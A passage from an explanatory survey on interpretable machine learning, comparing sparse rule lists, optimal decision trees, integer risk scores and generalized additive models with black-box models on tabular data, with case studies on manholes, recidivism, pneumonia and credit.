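Some features predicted well for the wrong reason. When workers repaired a manhole after a serious event, they often installed extra neutral cables, which carry no current. The cable records described only the recent state of the grid, so a high share of neutral cables could be the result of a fire the model was supposed to predict, and the team concluded that it could not use this feature. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool for finding outliers and false predictors. It collected the raw and processed records for a single manhole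 so that an engineer could judge whether the manhole's rank made sense. Such a case study had previously taken days.

In a blind test on 2009 events in the Bronx, the top tenth of the ranking contained eight of the 18 manholes that had serious events, compared with about two expected by chance. The ranking was clearly informative, but with only 18 manholes, each one changes the result by more than five percentage points, so a test of this size can't distinguish between similar algorithms.

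Rudin gives no table of results to support her figure of at most a 1% difference between algorithms on a fixed data set. In 2025 she added that boosting and support vector machines, another type of black box, gave no improvement over logistic regression. In their earlier account, Rudin and colleagues also wrote that careful data processing mattered more than the choice of algorithm. They said any reasonable algorithm would do well with good features and labels, and none would be useful with bad ones.

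The size of the gain from better features is harder to establish. The best numbers come from a parallel project on feeders, the high-voltage cables that supply the local grid. The 15% of feeders ranked riskiest accounted for less than 30% of failures in 2005 and more than 60% by 2008. That is a far larger change than 1%, but the system changed in several ways over those years, so some of the improvement may not have come from the features.

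### Where the two explanations disagree

Rotation distinguishes the two explanations most clearly. Each rotated row corresponds to one original row, so the outcome is just as random as before. If noise alone determined which models did well, rotation should have made no difference.

Breiman's letters data are a problem for the other explanation. The 16 columns are named measurements, such as the letter's width and its number of dark pixels, and there is little noise, since people can nearly always identify the letter. CART still did much worse than the forest. Part of this may be CART's fault, and one could argue about how meaningful the measurements are. Either way, a readable tree is at a disadvantage here because it needs at least one leaf for each of the 26 letters.

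| Case | Prediction from noise alone | Prediction from named features alone | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes: noisy, named columns | Small gap | Small gap | 1.1 points |
| Letters: little noise, named columns | Gap can be large | Small gap | 9.0 points |
| Rotated tables: same noise, mixed columns | No change | Models that use single columns get worse | Tree ensembles fell behind networks |
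| Manholes: noisy, raw records | Features matter little | Simple models do well once people build features | Algorithms tied on the processed data |

Poker is an even clearer example than letters. Suppose a table lists the suit and rank of five cards, and the task is to recognise a flush, a hand in which all five suits match. Every column has a clear meaning and the data has no noise. Yet each suit is equally common among flushes and other hands, so an additive model of the individual suits learns nothing. With a column for the number of different suits, a single test identifies a flush. Much of the first job can therefore remain even when the columns have good names. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded deterministic tables, mostly from games such as poker and chess, because they considered them very different from most real tables, so their benchmark can't show how large the gap is on such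 problems.

Predicting a noisy outcome from images, such as whether a woman will develop cancer within five years of a mammogram, is the opposite case. Suppose that without noise a rule over pixels would err on 40% of cases and a network on 2%. By the formula in the previous section, flipping 20% of the labels changes these error rates to 44% and about 21%. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 23, which is still large. Noise would make a simple model more competitive only if someone first turned the image into useful measurements. The manhole tickets are a similar case with text, since people had to build the features before logistic regression could do well. They are weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because the language models that could now read such tickets did not exist in 2012.

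The packing argument is consistent with both explanations, because whether good complex models have simple models close to them depends on what the input columns represent. Such simple models are plausible when the columns are features like age and prior arrests, but not when they are individual pixels, no matter how noisy the outcome is.

### Questions to ask of a new data set

- **Does each column mean the same thing in every row?** If an expert can also say which values should raise the prediction, a readable model has a good chance. For numerical columns, an analyst can rotate the table and refit boosted trees. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the original columns are worth keeping separate.
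- **What did people leave out when they built the table?** If the original notes, scans or tracings are available, comparing a black box with and without them gives an estimate of what the columns lack.
- **Could any column be a consequence of the outcome?** Neutral cables were, and a black box could have used them without anyone noticing.
- **Does the answer depend on a relation between columns, such as matching suits?** If so, try adding the relation as a column before giving up on a simple model. This matters most when the outcome has little noise, because every pattern that the model misses then shows up as avoidable error.

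## Fitting sparse rules and scoring systems

Once a table has meaningful columns, the next step is to find the best small model that uses them. The smallest uses a single column. In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), Robert Holte divided each column's values into ranges, predicted the most common outcome in each range, and kept the column whose rule made the fewest training errors. On most of 16 standard data sets, that rule was only about three percentage points less accurate than a pruned decision tree. A one-column rule takes moments to fit and provides a baseline for judging how much accuracy a larger model adds.

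### Finding the best rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how CORELS chooses a list. It minimises

$$R(d)=\ell(d)+\lambda K,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that list $d$ misclassifies, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. For recidivism, Angelino and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and trained on 6,217 people at a time, so each rule had to prevent about 31 errors.

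CORELS built its rules from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These can form 1.8 million lists of three rules and almost 25 billion of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them by using *branch and bound*. It builds each list from the top, and later rules cannot correct mistakes made by earlier ones. If the first $K$ rules misclassify a share $\ell_p$ of all cases, every list that starts with them must score at least $\ell_p+\lambda K$.

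Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, which gives a score of 0.35. If some other first rule misclassifies 36% of people by itself, any list that starts with it scores at least 0.365. CORELS can discard all those lists, including 1.7 million with four rules, without evaluating them.

Other bounds shrink the search further. A rule that correctly classifies less than a share $\lambda$ of the cases can't be worth its penalty. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, the search extends only the better one. The search stops when no remaining list could beat the best one found, which proves that list is optimal. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions supplied, so the list still needs testing on new cases.

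The running time depends heavily on the penalty. The table shows average times for a problem with 46 conditions, predicting which people stopped and searched by New York police had a weapon.

| Penalty per rule | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 1% | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.25% | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

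Most of the time goes into proving that nothing better exists. An analyst who can live without the proof can often stop much sooner.

### Searching over whole trees

CART starts at the top of the tree with the split that best separates the outcomes, does the same within each branch, and never revises an earlier split. This *greedy* method can miss features that matter only in combination. In the parity problem with two switches, for example, neither switch alone separates the outcomes better than an irrelevant column, so CART may split on that column instead. A search over whole trees would find the four-leaf tree that solves the problem.

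GOSDT, the algorithm from Lin, Zhong and colleagues' *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), searches over whole trees, with a penalty for each leaf instead of each rule. It treats the training cases that reach a branch as a separate, smaller problem. Different sequences of questions can lead to the same cases, so GOSDT solves that problem once and reuses the answer. It also drops a split as soon as the lowest possible scores of its two branches add up to more than the score another split is guaranteed to achieve. For Monk 2, a standard logic puzzle, the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a 16-leaf tree from CART and a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT.

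Optimal trees usually improve only modestly on the accuracy of greedy ones. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were more accurate by one to two percentage points on average, and by up to ten on some data sets. In Breiman's table, a gain of one or two points would erase CART's gap on diabetes but leave most of its nine-point gap on letters. The comparisons may even overstate the gain, because they usually hold both kinds of tree to the same size, and a CART tree without that limit can make up for a poor split with further splits. Rudin is right that CART doesn't show the limits of decision trees, but better search seems to help more with making trees smaller than with making them more accurate.

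For some problems, no short tree is accurate, so no search can find one. In Breiman's letters data, the 26 letters are about equally common, and a seven-leaf tree can predict at most seven of them, so it must get more than 70% of cases wrong. His random forest got 3.4% wrong.

### Running times and size limits for trees

In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical limit for optimal trees at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features, with a running time of about ten minutes. Data with numerical columns soon exceeds that limit, because every possible threshold becomes a separate yes-or-no feature. The 23 columns of the FICO credit data become 1,917 features, and nine columns of Dutch recidivism data become 53,890.

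In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) use a black box to reduce the number of thresholds to search. They fit boosted trees, keep only the thresholds that those trees use, and remove the least important ones until training performance starts to fall. They also use the black box's errors on each group of cases as a guess at the lowest achievable error, and stop searching a branch once a small tree matches it. On one split of the COMPAS data, this produced a seven-leaf tree in half a second and a nine-leaf tree in 35 seconds, with test accuracies of 68.9% and 69.6%. Searches that used every threshold hit a 30-minute limit or ran out of memory. Rudin and colleagues report that GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find their seven-leaf tree for the FICO data.

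McTavish and colleagues also prove that single trees 15 levels deep are, as a class, at least as flexible as ensembles of 100 three-level trees. But a tree that deep can have more than 32,000 leaves, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a readable tree. They call the bound conservative, and in their experiments much smaller trees came close to the black box's accuracy.

SPLIT, the method of Babbar and colleagues, saves time by searching thoroughly only near the top of the tree, where greedy choices do the most harm because they affect every later split. It finds the best upper part of the tree on the assumption that the lower splits will be greedy, then improves the lower branches separately. On a bicycle rental dataset, SPLIT took about ten seconds, GOSDT took about a thousand, and a faster version of SPLIT took about one. Exact methods for numerical columns remain slow. *Anytime Optimal Decision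 Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) puts their practical limit at three or four levels.

### Scores with whole-number points

Doctors have long used scoring systems, another kind of sparse model, which add up a few points. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. A panel of experts chose those points, but an algorithm can also learn them from data.

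RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) introduce in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, does this by solving

$$\min_{b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathbf 1[b_j\neq0],\qquad s_i=b_0+\sum_j b_jx_{ij}.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened to person $i$ and −1 if it did not, $x_{ij}$ is that person's value for feature $j$, and $b_j$ is the number of points for that feature. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −10 to 10. The first term is the *logistic loss*, which is largest when the score strongly predicts the wrong outcome. The second term adds $\lambda$ for each feature used. Because $\lambda$ is now in units of logistic loss, $\lambda=0.01$ no longer means one percentage point of accuracy.

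The traditional shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. To get a short list of features, analysts usually add a penalty that shrinks all the weights towards zero, so even the useful ones may be too small before rounding. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Someone with only the last three features loses 0.85 from their total, which lowers their estimated odds by a factor of 2.3. Rounding each weight separately also misses chances to make the errors offset each other.

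Doubling the weights first helps. They then round to 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the model halves the total before converting it to a risk. The difficulty is choosing the multiplier. FasterRisk works in three steps:

1. It searches for a few features and unrounded weights that predict well, without the penalty that shrinks all the weights.
2. It swaps features to collect other models that are nearly as good.
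3. For each model it tries a range of multipliers, 20 by default, and rounds the weights one at a time while keeping the loss low.

Liu and colleagues report that FasterRisk takes minutes on a laptop and produces many scores to choose from. It limits the loss from rounding but can't prove that a score is optimal. RiskSLIM can prove this. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of cases, but its search can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ustun and Rudin point out that if a score proven optimal still predicts badly, the analyst knows that the constraints are too strict.

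Shortcuts in simplifying a model can make it less useful in practice. Goel and colleagues, for example, reduced a 98-variable regression for finding weapons to its three largest weights, rounded to 3, 1 and 1. Angelino and colleagues found that police officers using this score would have to search over 30% of the people they stopped to find about as many weapons as the best CORELS list found by searching well under 25%. The difference can't be attributed to rounding alone, because the score also left out 95 variables.

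### Three rules against COMPAS

The three CORELS rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They therefore predict arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 45-year-old with three. The 22-year-old's lawyer could point out that the prediction would be different if the client were two years older. Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS could work that out for a COMPAS prediction.

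Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS and COMPAS on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. CORELS was wrong on 33.5% of test cases and COMPAS on 34.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Predicting no arrest for everyone would be wrong for 46%. The CORELS figure is an average over ten lists, each fitted to a different part of the data and slightly different from the list above. Both methods wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black people and wrongly predicted no arrest more often for white people, although the CORELS lists did not use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest this happened because Black people in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records.

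CORELS's tie with COMPAS is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. CORELS also tied with random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, which is more relevant to the question of complexity. But that comparison somewhat favoured CORELS, because the black boxes ran with default settings and received age and prior offences only in broad bands.

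A short model is also easier to fill in correctly. If a clerk mistypes each entry with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among the 130 entries that COMPAS requires is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx0.73.$$

It is about 3% for the three entries that the list uses. But many errors in a long questionnaire would barely change the score, while a single wrong entry can reverse the list's prediction.

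Perhaps any reasonable method would have tied on this problem. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that paid online participants with no expertise in criminal justice predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS. So did a linear model that used only age and prior convictions. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues replicated the result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people on three other data sets. The gap was largest when people weren't told after each answer whether it was right.

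This reply supports algorithms over human judgement but does not show that complicated algorithms beat simple ones. The objection therefore still holds for other problems, since noise this heavy shrinks any gap between models. But the tie is still useful to someone choosing a model for Broward County. With 6,907 people, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points, so COMPAS is very unlikely to be much more accurate than the rules.

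### Two medical scores

Liu and colleagues used FasterRisk to estimate whether a breast lesion is malignant in patients who had a biopsy.

| Finding | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |

A 65-year-old with an oval, sharply defined lesion scores −4, which means a risk of 13.8%. A 50-year-old with an irregular lesion and neither kind of margin scores 4, which means a risk of 64.8%. The score's AUC was 0.854 on the training data and 0.853 on the test data, so it did not overfit. A second score from the same run, which replaced oval shape with an age of 45 or over, reached an AUC of 0.859. We can't tell from these figures alone whether a black box would do better.

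Hospital wards use the Modified Early Warning Score, a widely used score that adds points for abnormal vital signs, to spot patients who are getting worse. *Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression for Predicting Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Churpek et al., 2016) tested it on almost 270,000 admissions and found an AUC of 0.70, against 0.80 for a random forest. But the forest also used laboratory results, and the score's points had not been fitted to these data. A logistic regression with the same inputs as the forest, and a fitted curve for each numerical input, reached 0.77. A readable model could therefore close most of the 0.10 gap, although this regression was much less sparse than the score.

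### Signs that the fit has failed

- The rules change when the training data change slightly. The recidivism lists were nearly the same across all ten parts of the data at a penalty of 0.005, but smaller penalties made lists longer and less stable. Changing rules with steady accuracy may only mean that many models are equally good. Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 near-optimal trees for the COMPAS data. In that case the predictions may be sound, but no single tree is a reliable guide to what causes reoffending.
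- Accuracy improves when the search can use more thresholds. Some programs save time by never splitting between neighbouring cases with the same label. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this apparently harmless step lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Thresholds borrowed from a black box can also cost accuracy if that black box predicts poorly, so McTavish and colleagues advise checking it first.
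- The "optimal" tree does worse on the training data than a CART tree of the same size. The search has probably stopped too early. Some exact methods perfect the left side of a tree before they start on the right, and Kiossou and colleagues warn that an interrupted search can leave a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Their own method starts from greedy choices and gradually allows more departures from them. If the program reports how far the best model might be from the optimum, the analyst can see whether more computing time could still help.

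## Fitting generalized additive models

The hospital-ward regression with a fitted curve for each numerical input is a generalized additive model, which has the form

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $f_j$ is the *shape function* of feature $j$, a learned curve that gives the feature's contribution at each of its values. The *link function* $g$ adapts the sum to the type of outcome. It usually changes nothing for numerical outcomes, but for yes-or-no outcomes it is normally the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

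Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a generalized additive model to deaths from pneumonia. Its baseline log-odds of about −2.2 correspond to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%.

The curves alone can't represent an effect of one feature that depends on another. An extension called GA²M adds terms for a set $P$ of chosen pairs:

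$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

An analyst can draw each pair term as a heat map. Pair terms can capture the parity of two switches, meaning whether an odd number of them are on, but they are as useless as single curves for the parity of three.

### Boosting one feature at a time

Statisticians traditionally fit the curves with splines, which are smoothly joined polynomials. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software, builds them from tiny trees:

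1. Divide each numerical feature into bins. CRAN's *Package {ebm}*, the manual for the R version, sets a default maximum of 1,024. Trees can split only between bins, which speeds up the search.
2. Set the baseline from the average outcome and start every curve at zero.
3. Take one feature and fit a small tree, with two leaves by default, that uses only this feature to predict the current model's errors. Multiply the tree's output by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and add the result to the feature's curve.
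4. Move to the next feature, using the updated errors, and keep cycling through the features for up to thousands of rounds. Stop when accuracy on held-back data no longer improves.
5. Repeat the process on random samples of the training data and average the curves. The spread between samples provides error bars.
6. Keep these curves fixed and rank the pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could remove. Add the best $k$ pairs, fitting them with small trees that use both features.

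If the model's score for people over 70 is too low by 0.2, one round at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the age curve there by only 0.002. The low rate keeps the model from attributing all of a shared effect to one feature just because that feature was fitted first. Each tree in the first stage uses a single feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to one step-shaped curve. Ordinary boosted trees don't reduce to one curve per feature because they mix several features within a tree.

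*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced FAST, a shortcut for ranking pairs of features. FAST cuts each feature in a pair once, which sorts the cases into four groups, and checks how well one constant per group predicts the remaining errors. It may therefore rank a pair too low if the pair's pattern is too complex for four constants to capture.

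*Neural additive models*, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, learn each curve with a small neural network and train all the networks together. The analyst still reads one curve per feature. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, found that these models overfitted badly with their standard settings. On the FICO credit data they took 404 seconds to train, against less than two seconds for an EBM, and had an F1 of 0.62 against 0.73. (F1 balances false alarms against missed cases, and higher is better.) The settings seem to be the cause, because *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy on the same data with plainer networks and little training, compared with 72.8% for an EBM.

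### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a *lower* risk of death for patients with asthma.

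The pattern was real. Hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Patients with asthma also tended to seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) later pointed out. But the project's goal was to decide whom to admit, and a hospital that followed the rule might have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

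The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining. They were more worried about similar patterns nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with pairs to 14,199 of the project's patients, using 46 features. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and its graph showed this clearly. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, probably for similar reasons. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well, but the pattern did not appear in the readable rules.

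An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. Choosing how much asthma should raise the risk takes medical judgement, because the data don't show how these patients would have fared at home. Editing the term is safer than dropping the asthma column and refitting, because refitting could shift part of the effect onto related features such as wheezing.

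Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on this problem and on a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table shows the AUCs.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

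The pneumonia test set contained roughly 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.01. The GAMs may have ranked first there by chance, but a large advantage for the black boxes is unlikely. The readmission test covered 100,823 patients, so the tie there between boosted trees and the GAM with pairs is stronger evidence. For pneumonia, logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 64 to 68. Giving the GAM with pairs the same ranges lowered its AUC by about 0.01, so most of its lead over logistic regression came from learning the curves directly.

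The repaired model would probably do slightly worse on the pneumonia test set, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Anyone who picked a model by test accuracy alone would therefore tend to pick the dangerous, unrepaired version. Caruana (2022) describes that version as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

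### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company where Hoadley had built his scorecard, ran a public contest with Google and several universities. Contestants had to use a black box to predict whether people would repay a line of credit, and then explain it. Rudin and Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that their team submitted a readable model instead.

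In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), Chen, Lin and colleagues describe a model that sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as past delinquency and recent credit inquiries. A small additive score gives the risk for each group, and a second score combines the ten risks. The model isn't strictly a GAM, because each group's total passes through a curve before the final sum, but a person can follow both layers. The researchers found it as accurate as neural networks, and it had 73.8% accuracy in the comparison of seven models described earlier.

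Ordinary GAMs do just as well on these data. Zschech and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.725 for an EBM, 0.716 for a neural network and 0.710 for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. These differences are about as large as the variation between parts of the data, so the models are best treated as tied. The black boxes ran mostly with default settings, and tuning might have improved their scores a little. Logistic regression reached 0.718, so curves are hardly needed for this problem. The comparison is good evidence that lenders can do without a black box, but it is little help in judging how well GAMs fit complicated patterns.

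### Where single curves fall short

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared models on a harder test, 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals. Always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 181.

| Model | RMSE (bikes per hour) |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 141.9 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 |
| Single CART tree, default settings | 58.6 |
| Deep neural network | 56.1 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 |
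| XGBoost | 40.6 |

The EBM without pairs has more than twice the error of XGBoost, in large part because the effect of the hour depends on the type of day. In a model from *Interpretability-by-Design*, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A single curve for the hour must fall between these values, so it is badly wrong for both types of day.

Adding pairwise interactions to the explainable boosting machine (EBM) closes 85% of the gap, leaving a difference of nine bikes per hour. Even the CART tree beats the EBM without interactions, but by default these trees grow until they fit the training data almost perfectly, so they have far too many leaves to read.

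This fits the argument that noise shrinks accuracy gaps. XGBoost explains about 95% of the variance in rentals, so little of that variance can be noise. On the much noisier credit data, adding pairwise interactions to an EBM raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 72.9%.

### Too many plots, too jagged to read

Koike argues that people can't really read the more accurate EBM. Its curves and heat maps have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, so a practitioner can't tell whether they agree with what experts know. The number of plots makes this worse. Koike's EBM used a default limit of five pairs per feature, which allows up to 65 heat maps for the 13 bike-sharing features. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 4,456 terms. They examined it through individual patients, for whom often fewer than 100 terms mattered, rather than reading the whole model.

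Koike's remedy, the Bivariate Additive Model (BAM), limits each pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. In its simplest form, the term is

$$f_k(z)=a_k\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(z-b_k)^{\top}C_k^{-1}(z-b_k)\right),$$

where $z$ holds the values of two features, $a_k$ is the height of the hill, $b_k$ is its centre, and $C_k$ sets its width and tilt. The full version also allows different slopes on opposite sides. Training chooses the pairs. A BAM for survival on the Titanic needs only three terms, one of which is a hill centred on women in first class.

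With 15 terms, BAM had an RMSE of 66.0 on the bike data, far lower than the EBM without pairs but a third higher than the EBM with pairs. Its RMSE was also 27% higher than that of the EBM with pairs on California house prices and 8% higher on wine quality. Koike calls BAM's accuracy comparable to that of standard GAMs, which is a little generous, since BAM did slightly worse than the EBM without pairs on four of the six data sets.

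Some of the jagged detail may also be real. Caruana and colleagues found that models fitted to the pneumonia data with smooth splines missed details in the curves and were only about as accurate as logistic regression.

Other researchers have simplified the plots differently. For yes-or-no outcomes, *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces each numerical feature's curve with at most one low and one high cut-off. On German credit data, its AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.792 for an EBM without pairs. *Interpretability-by-Design* replaces heat maps with several curves for the same feature, such as separate curves for the hour on working days and on days off. Its default model had an RMSE of 62.4 on the bike data.

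That paper also reports a test of whether people can read the plots. Twenty-five participants answered questions about how the hour affects rentals, and got 54% right with the separate curves and 34% with heat maps. Participants with more machine learning expertise did no better with the heat maps. Everyone used the separate curves first, after a warm-up, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But 34% is a poor score for reading a kind of model that its supporters call fully transparent, and this result supports Koike's complaint.

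### When correlated features distort the curves

Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice. A GAM's predictions depend only on the sum of the two curves, and for any function $h$,

$$f_1(x)+f_2(x)=[f_1(x)+h(x)]+[f_2(x)-h(x)].$$

When two columns are perfectly correlated, the model could put the whole effect on one column, split it evenly between them, or give one a steep rise that the other cancels. All of these options give the same predictions on such data. Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder version of the problem, which statisticians call *concurvity*.

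Because an EBM cycles through the features in small steps, it tends to split a shared effect between them. Someone who reads only one curve will then underestimate the effect. The error bars may not reveal this, since each random sample can lead to much the same split. Other GAMs split shared effects differently. On census data about income, Zschech and colleagues' EBM gave several features almost equal importance, while GAMI-Net, a GAM built from neural networks, relied mostly on one.

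Pair terms have the same problem. Charran R and Das Mahapatra (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warn that redundant features can produce spurious interactions in EBMs. On bike data, *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) found that the interaction between hour and temperature was weak in an EBM but strong, and differently shaped, in GAMI-Net.

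When two features are correlated, the analyst can check them by removing one and refitting the model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed feature can stay out. If the other feature's curve changes a lot, the two curves can only be interpreted together. Plotting the number of cases in each part of a curve also helps. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, meaning normal or not measured, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120, but the fitted curve still covered that range.

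### Choosing the number of pairs

Software defaults are a poor guide to how many feature pairs to include. Koike's version of the EBM allowed five pairs per feature, while the R package's default is 0.9. Caruana and colleagues instead used cross-validation and kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs in their pneumonia model.

An analyst can fit models with, for example, 0, 5, 10 and 20 pairs and keep the smallest number whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The credit data would probably need none. On the bike data, ten pairs reduced the RMSE from 100.2 to 54.8 in the *Interpretability-by-Design* experiments, where XGBoost reached 39.4. Koike's RMSE of 49.4 suggests that dozens more pairs would reduce the error by only about five bikes per hour, although the data were prepared differently in the two experiments. An analyst can also use a tabular foundation model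 to help choose which pairs to include, as a later section describes.

The analyst should not use the test data to make this choice, or the final accuracy will look too good. Once the number is settled, an expert should look at each heat map, and the analyst can delete any that make no sense and measure how much accuracy is lost.

If a black box is still much more accurate after many pairs have been added, the pattern may involve three or more features. *Interpretability-by-Design* includes an artificial example in which the effect of one feature depends on the signs of two others. An EBM with pairs explained 71% of the variance, while a model with a separate curve for each combination of signs explained 99%. In such cases, as with the poker hands, adding a new column may help more than adding further pairs.

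## Measuring the accuracy gap on tabular data

GAMs tied with boosted trees on the credit data but made clearly larger errors on the bicycle data. Finding out which result is more typical requires a fair comparison across many datasets.

### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons that leave the black boxes on default settings, as the CORELS and FICO comparisons mostly did, tend to understate the accuracy gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 tables, with default settings and after a long search for better ones. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, had almost the same rating, 1,202 and 1,206. After tuning and averaging over several settings, the EBM reached 1,292 and LightGBM 1,532, so LightGBM should do better on about 80% of tables.

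A fair comparison also needs strong models of both kinds. On a dataset of diamond prices, the RMSE was 1,144 for a linear model, 612 for an EBM and 521 for CatBoost, another program for boosted trees. If the linear model were the only interpretable model tested, interpretability would appear to more than double the error. The EBM's error is 18% higher than CatBoost's.

A single split into training and test data is rarely enough to rank models. On a table of 768 patients tested for diabetes, a model's AUC typically varied by about 0.024 from one split to another. The average AUCs of 12 of the 14 tuned models were between 0.827 and 0.840, so almost any of those 12 could have ranked first on a single split. Erickson and colleagues used 30 splits for small tables and nine for larger ones, and chose each model's settings by cross-validation within the training data.

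A benchmark should also state how large a readable model may be. Most results list an EBM under the same name whether it has no heat maps or 65. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits decision trees to six levels, or at most 64 leaves, a clear rule though 64 leaves is generous.

Finally, the results should include the size of the differences, because a loss by 0.001 and a loss by half the error produce the same ranking.

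### Benchmarks of interpretable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Tuning the models took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

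This is better evidence than any single contest. But a "strict" trade-off would mean that the black box always wins, and a benchmark can refute that even if black boxes win more often than not. Twenty tables are also too few to detect a moderate advantage from wins alone. If two models were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least 14 of the 20 tables more than 10% of the time.

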